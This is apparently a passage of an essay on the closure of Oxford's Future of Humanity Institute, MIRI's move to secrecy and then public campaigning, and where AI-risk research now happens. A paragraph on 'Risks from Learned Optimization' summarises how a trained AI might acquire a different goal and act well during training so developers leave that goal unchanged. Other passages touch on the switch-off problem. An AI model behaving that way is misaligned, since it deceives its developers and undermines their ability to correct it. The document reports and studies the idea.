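FHI's staff mostly blamed the university. Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. His colleagues began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit equal to 308 emails. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

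In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. The hiring ban probably did more harm. One commenter estimated that FHI still had about £10 million, so it could have survived for years without new donations. But its researchers were on two- or three-year contracts, so it would soon lose most of its staff if it could not replace those who left. The faculty allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

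The rules also stopped some of the work. Early in the pandemic, FHI's Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials in several governments. A philanthropist offered a grant to extend it to the whole world. Kulveit wanted to spend some of the money on outside software engineers, but the university found it too difficult to accept the grant on those terms, so the expansion never happened.

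Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years as FHI's administrator, gave a different account. He wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and that Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the biggest cause of the closure. He thought FHI could have repaired the relationship early on, but it praised administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing the problem that made those hours necessary. One of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left years before the freeze, so his evidence is about how the trouble began.

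The faculty's known complaints are small. Its administrators told FHI's staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough's magazine article also describes a SIM card that FHI bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of this comes close to explaining a ban on hiring. Either the faculty had more serious complaints that nobody has made public, or it had lost patience over the small ones.

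Cotton-Barratt made the most detailed criticism from inside FHI. He resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

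Sandberg concedes much of this in his history, though he also describes FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. He had good reason to defend FHI, which makes these admissions more credible.

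Flynn still held that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Some of Bostrom's admirers added that a more obedient director would have built a duller institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Bostrom had often been right to protect FHI's independence, even though this sometimes had serious drawbacks, but thought it had little to do with most of the administrative trouble. He seems right, because FHI needed independence to study superintelligence when other philosophers found the subject silly, but could file its risk assessments without giving up that independence.

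The two accounts are compatible. Oxford's administration was slow, and FHI, which knew this and benefited from Oxford's name, handled it badly. It is hard to say how much blame each deserves while the university has not made its account public.

### Departures and closure

The governance team was the first to leave, becoming an independent charity, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. At the time, GovAI told supporters it was leaving because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job and the university would not let him hold both posts. Both reasons may be true, since a group about to negotiate its exit from Oxford would have had good reason not to mention the restrictions.

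FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Senior staff also considered handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the physics faculty. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the association with Oxford. The talks with the physics faculty failed, and some staff suspected the philosophers of sabotage, though Ough reports no proof.

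In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was likely to publish it. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while describing how others would hear that claim. He apologised and called the email disgusting. Some FHI staff thought the apology itself was insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. That August the university told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

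The affair damaged FHI's reputation and left it without a director for months when it was already very weak. There is no good evidence that it caused the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the affair. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The earlier quarrel is enough to explain the closure, though an institution might prefer not to admit that the email was a reason.

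Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard the news in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come for his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Publicly, a spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after such a review. The spokesperson also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

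FHI's staff had anticipated some of this. In 2019 they wrote a shared document listing ways the institute might end, and many of them suggested some form of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. Another concern on the list was that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents and have little effect. One participant told Ough that the same seemed to have happened to the list itself.

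Sandberg (2024), in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. The comparison also fits FHI's earlier history, since Oxford had sheltered it when it was small and odd enough for nobody to mind.

### A more conventional neighbour

If unconventional work was FHI's main problem, a more conventional institute at Oxford should have done better. The Global Priorities Institute, founded there in 2018, was more conventional. It studied how to do the most good, and its philosophers, economists and psychologists wrote for ordinary academic journals. In his 2025 account of FHI's fall, Ough named it as a comparable body that had survived under the same faculty.

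Good academic work evidently did not guarantee an institute's survival at Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, though it had done much of what FHI's critics wished FHI had done. Its researchers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, it ran 20 academic workshops, and young economists from its training programme went on to Stanford, MIT and Chicago, among others. Its farewell page gives no reason for the closure, so it may have closed for quite different reasons than FHI did.

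Philosophers at this Oxford institute also published papers for and against ideas that had once come mostly from a mailing list. In 2011, it had been hard to find an academic who would even argue with the Singularity Institute. Now, in *Philosophical Studies*, David Thorstad argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superhuman levels, and Elliott Thornley treated the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off as a puzzle for decision theorists. Armstrong and MIRI had presented a workshop paper on the switch-off problem nine years earlier.

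Sandberg wrote that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably that its members shared a picture of the future that needed to be challenged more constantly. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, was harsher, telling Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes at another institute, thought FHI's years of academic work compared well with what famous outsiders such as Stephen Hawking had said on the subject.

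### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI was not part of a university, but it chose to give up a different source of credibility, publishing most of its research. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, announced that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. He worried that some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether every idea was safe to publish.

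The institute's staff had given Karnofsky a similar reason in 2011, and outsiders again had no way to check it. This time the secrecy seems to have hidden rather little. At the end of 2020 MIRI said its main new line of research had made too little progress and it was looking for another. Only MIRI's staff could say what had gone wrong, because nobody else had seen the work.

MIRI still kept its donors' support. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it about $7.7 million over two years, far more than in 2016, when outside reviewers had read MIRI's papers and been mostly unimpressed. MIRI could evidently raise more money than it had when it published many papers, even though it now published almost none. By then it depended on the trust of people who had known it for years, and that trust did little for its standing in universities.

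MIRI still published some research. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, who worked on the paper at MIRI, and four co-authors released "Risks from Learned Optimization". It describes how a system trained to achieve one goal might develop a different one, and might then behave well during training so that its developers don't change that goal. Researchers at universities and AI companies took up the idea and later tested versions of it. The paper spread as an online preprint, without a journal. Muehlhauser had claimed in 2011 that good work could succeed this way, and by 2019 there were enough specialists to make that possible.

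### From research to a public campaign

By 2022 Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity would probably fail to solve the problem in time. In March 2023 he argued in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many academics who worried about AI found this extreme. But he was now writing in a magazine with millions of readers, and two months later hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

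Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, and the strategy he published in January 2024 put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The researchers who worked on its older mathematical questions left later in 2024. A new team studied how countries might check each other's compliance with such an agreement, and published a draft treaty in November 2025.

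In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Little, Brown, a commercial publisher. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with. One of their main comparisons is with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. A superhuman AI might similarly end up pursuing a goal its makers never intended, and it would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build one with anything like present methods.

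The book became a New York Times bestseller, as Bostrom's had in 2014, and it drew the kind of endorsements that Karnofsky had once looked for and not found. It was praised by Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former head of the US central bank, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist who had helped lead the 2009 AAAI panel that found such warnings over-hyped. Selman's praise is the best evidence of the four, because he knows the field and had earlier been a sceptic. Bernanke has no more expertise in AI than Peter Thiel had in 2011, and people can praise a book as worth reading without agreeing with its title.

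Academic readers were divided, and some of the sharpest criticism came from people who already worried about AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, found the book disappointing. He thought its comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can train and test a system to keep its goal in new surroundings, and human evolution involved no such effort. He also complained that the book treated any misalignment as catastrophic. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, dismissed the argument as closer to science fiction than science.

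These objections are serious, and MacAskill's is the stronger because it concerns a particular step in the argument. In 2011, the experts were silent and Karnofsky had to guess what they were thinking. Reviewers now argued with Yudkowsky at length, even though he still had no degree or university post.

By the start of 2026, MIRI was mainly a campaigning organisation. In late 2025 it held its first public fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It asks governments to stop what the leading AI companies are doing, so it now needs attention from politicians and voters more than from journal editors.

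### What lasted, and what a university post is worth now

FHI's people kept most of their standing when they lost their posts. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom's work has been cited more than 31,000 times, and he is now founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. *Macrostrategy* is FHI's word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. A commenter who looked up the company register said the initiative dates from August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him and eight months before FHI closed. Oxford University Press had published *Superintelligence*, but Ideapress, a small commercial firm, published *Deep Utopia*, his 2024 book about life after AI has solved most human problems. He told Ough that he'd had his "fill of academia".

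Several of his colleagues also left universities. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Toby Ord and Moorhouse joined MacAskill at Forethought, which is based in Oxford but has no tie to the university. Sandberg went to a new independent institute in Stockholm. Others had gone to AI companies long before, including Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

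Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had "borrowed prestige from Oxford" and later brought Oxford more than it had borrowed. Others in the same discussion disagreed about which had brought prestige to the other. His account fits the history best. In 2005 almost nobody would have listened to an unknown institute on human extinction, but Oxford's name got FHI a hearing. By 2018 FHI's own name was enough for most of the people it wanted to reach. If Bostrom is right that he should have "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, FHI's staff overestimated how much they still needed Oxford's name.

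GovAI is the clearest test of whether researchers can leave a university without losing credibility. It has had no parent institution since 2021, and it says its researchers have published in *Science*, in the political science journal *International Organization* and at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. But GovAI began with an Oxford professor and several years of work at Oxford, so a new group without that history might find it harder to establish credibility outside a university.

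In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said that leading AI companies, government agencies and charities now pursue topics that once survived only "at the margins of a single philosophy department". Young researchers who want to study AI risk no longer need a panel of philosophers to approve their appointment. AI companies pay far more than universities and have the computers and unreleased models. For technical work on the newest systems, a job at one of these companies is probably more useful than an Oxford fellowship, and other specialists will take the results just as seriously.

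An employee of an AI company has an obvious interest in what the public concludes about AI, and may need permission to publish. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. When some 30 governments wanted a shared scientific report on AI safety, they had Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, lead it. Bengio's scientific record mattered more than his employer, but an executive at one of the companies the report was about would have been an awkward choice.

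Universities also still train people and can award doctorates, which charities can't. Oxford continued with the subject after it closed FHI, and within four months it had announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff. At Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on AI safety and governance and also works with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
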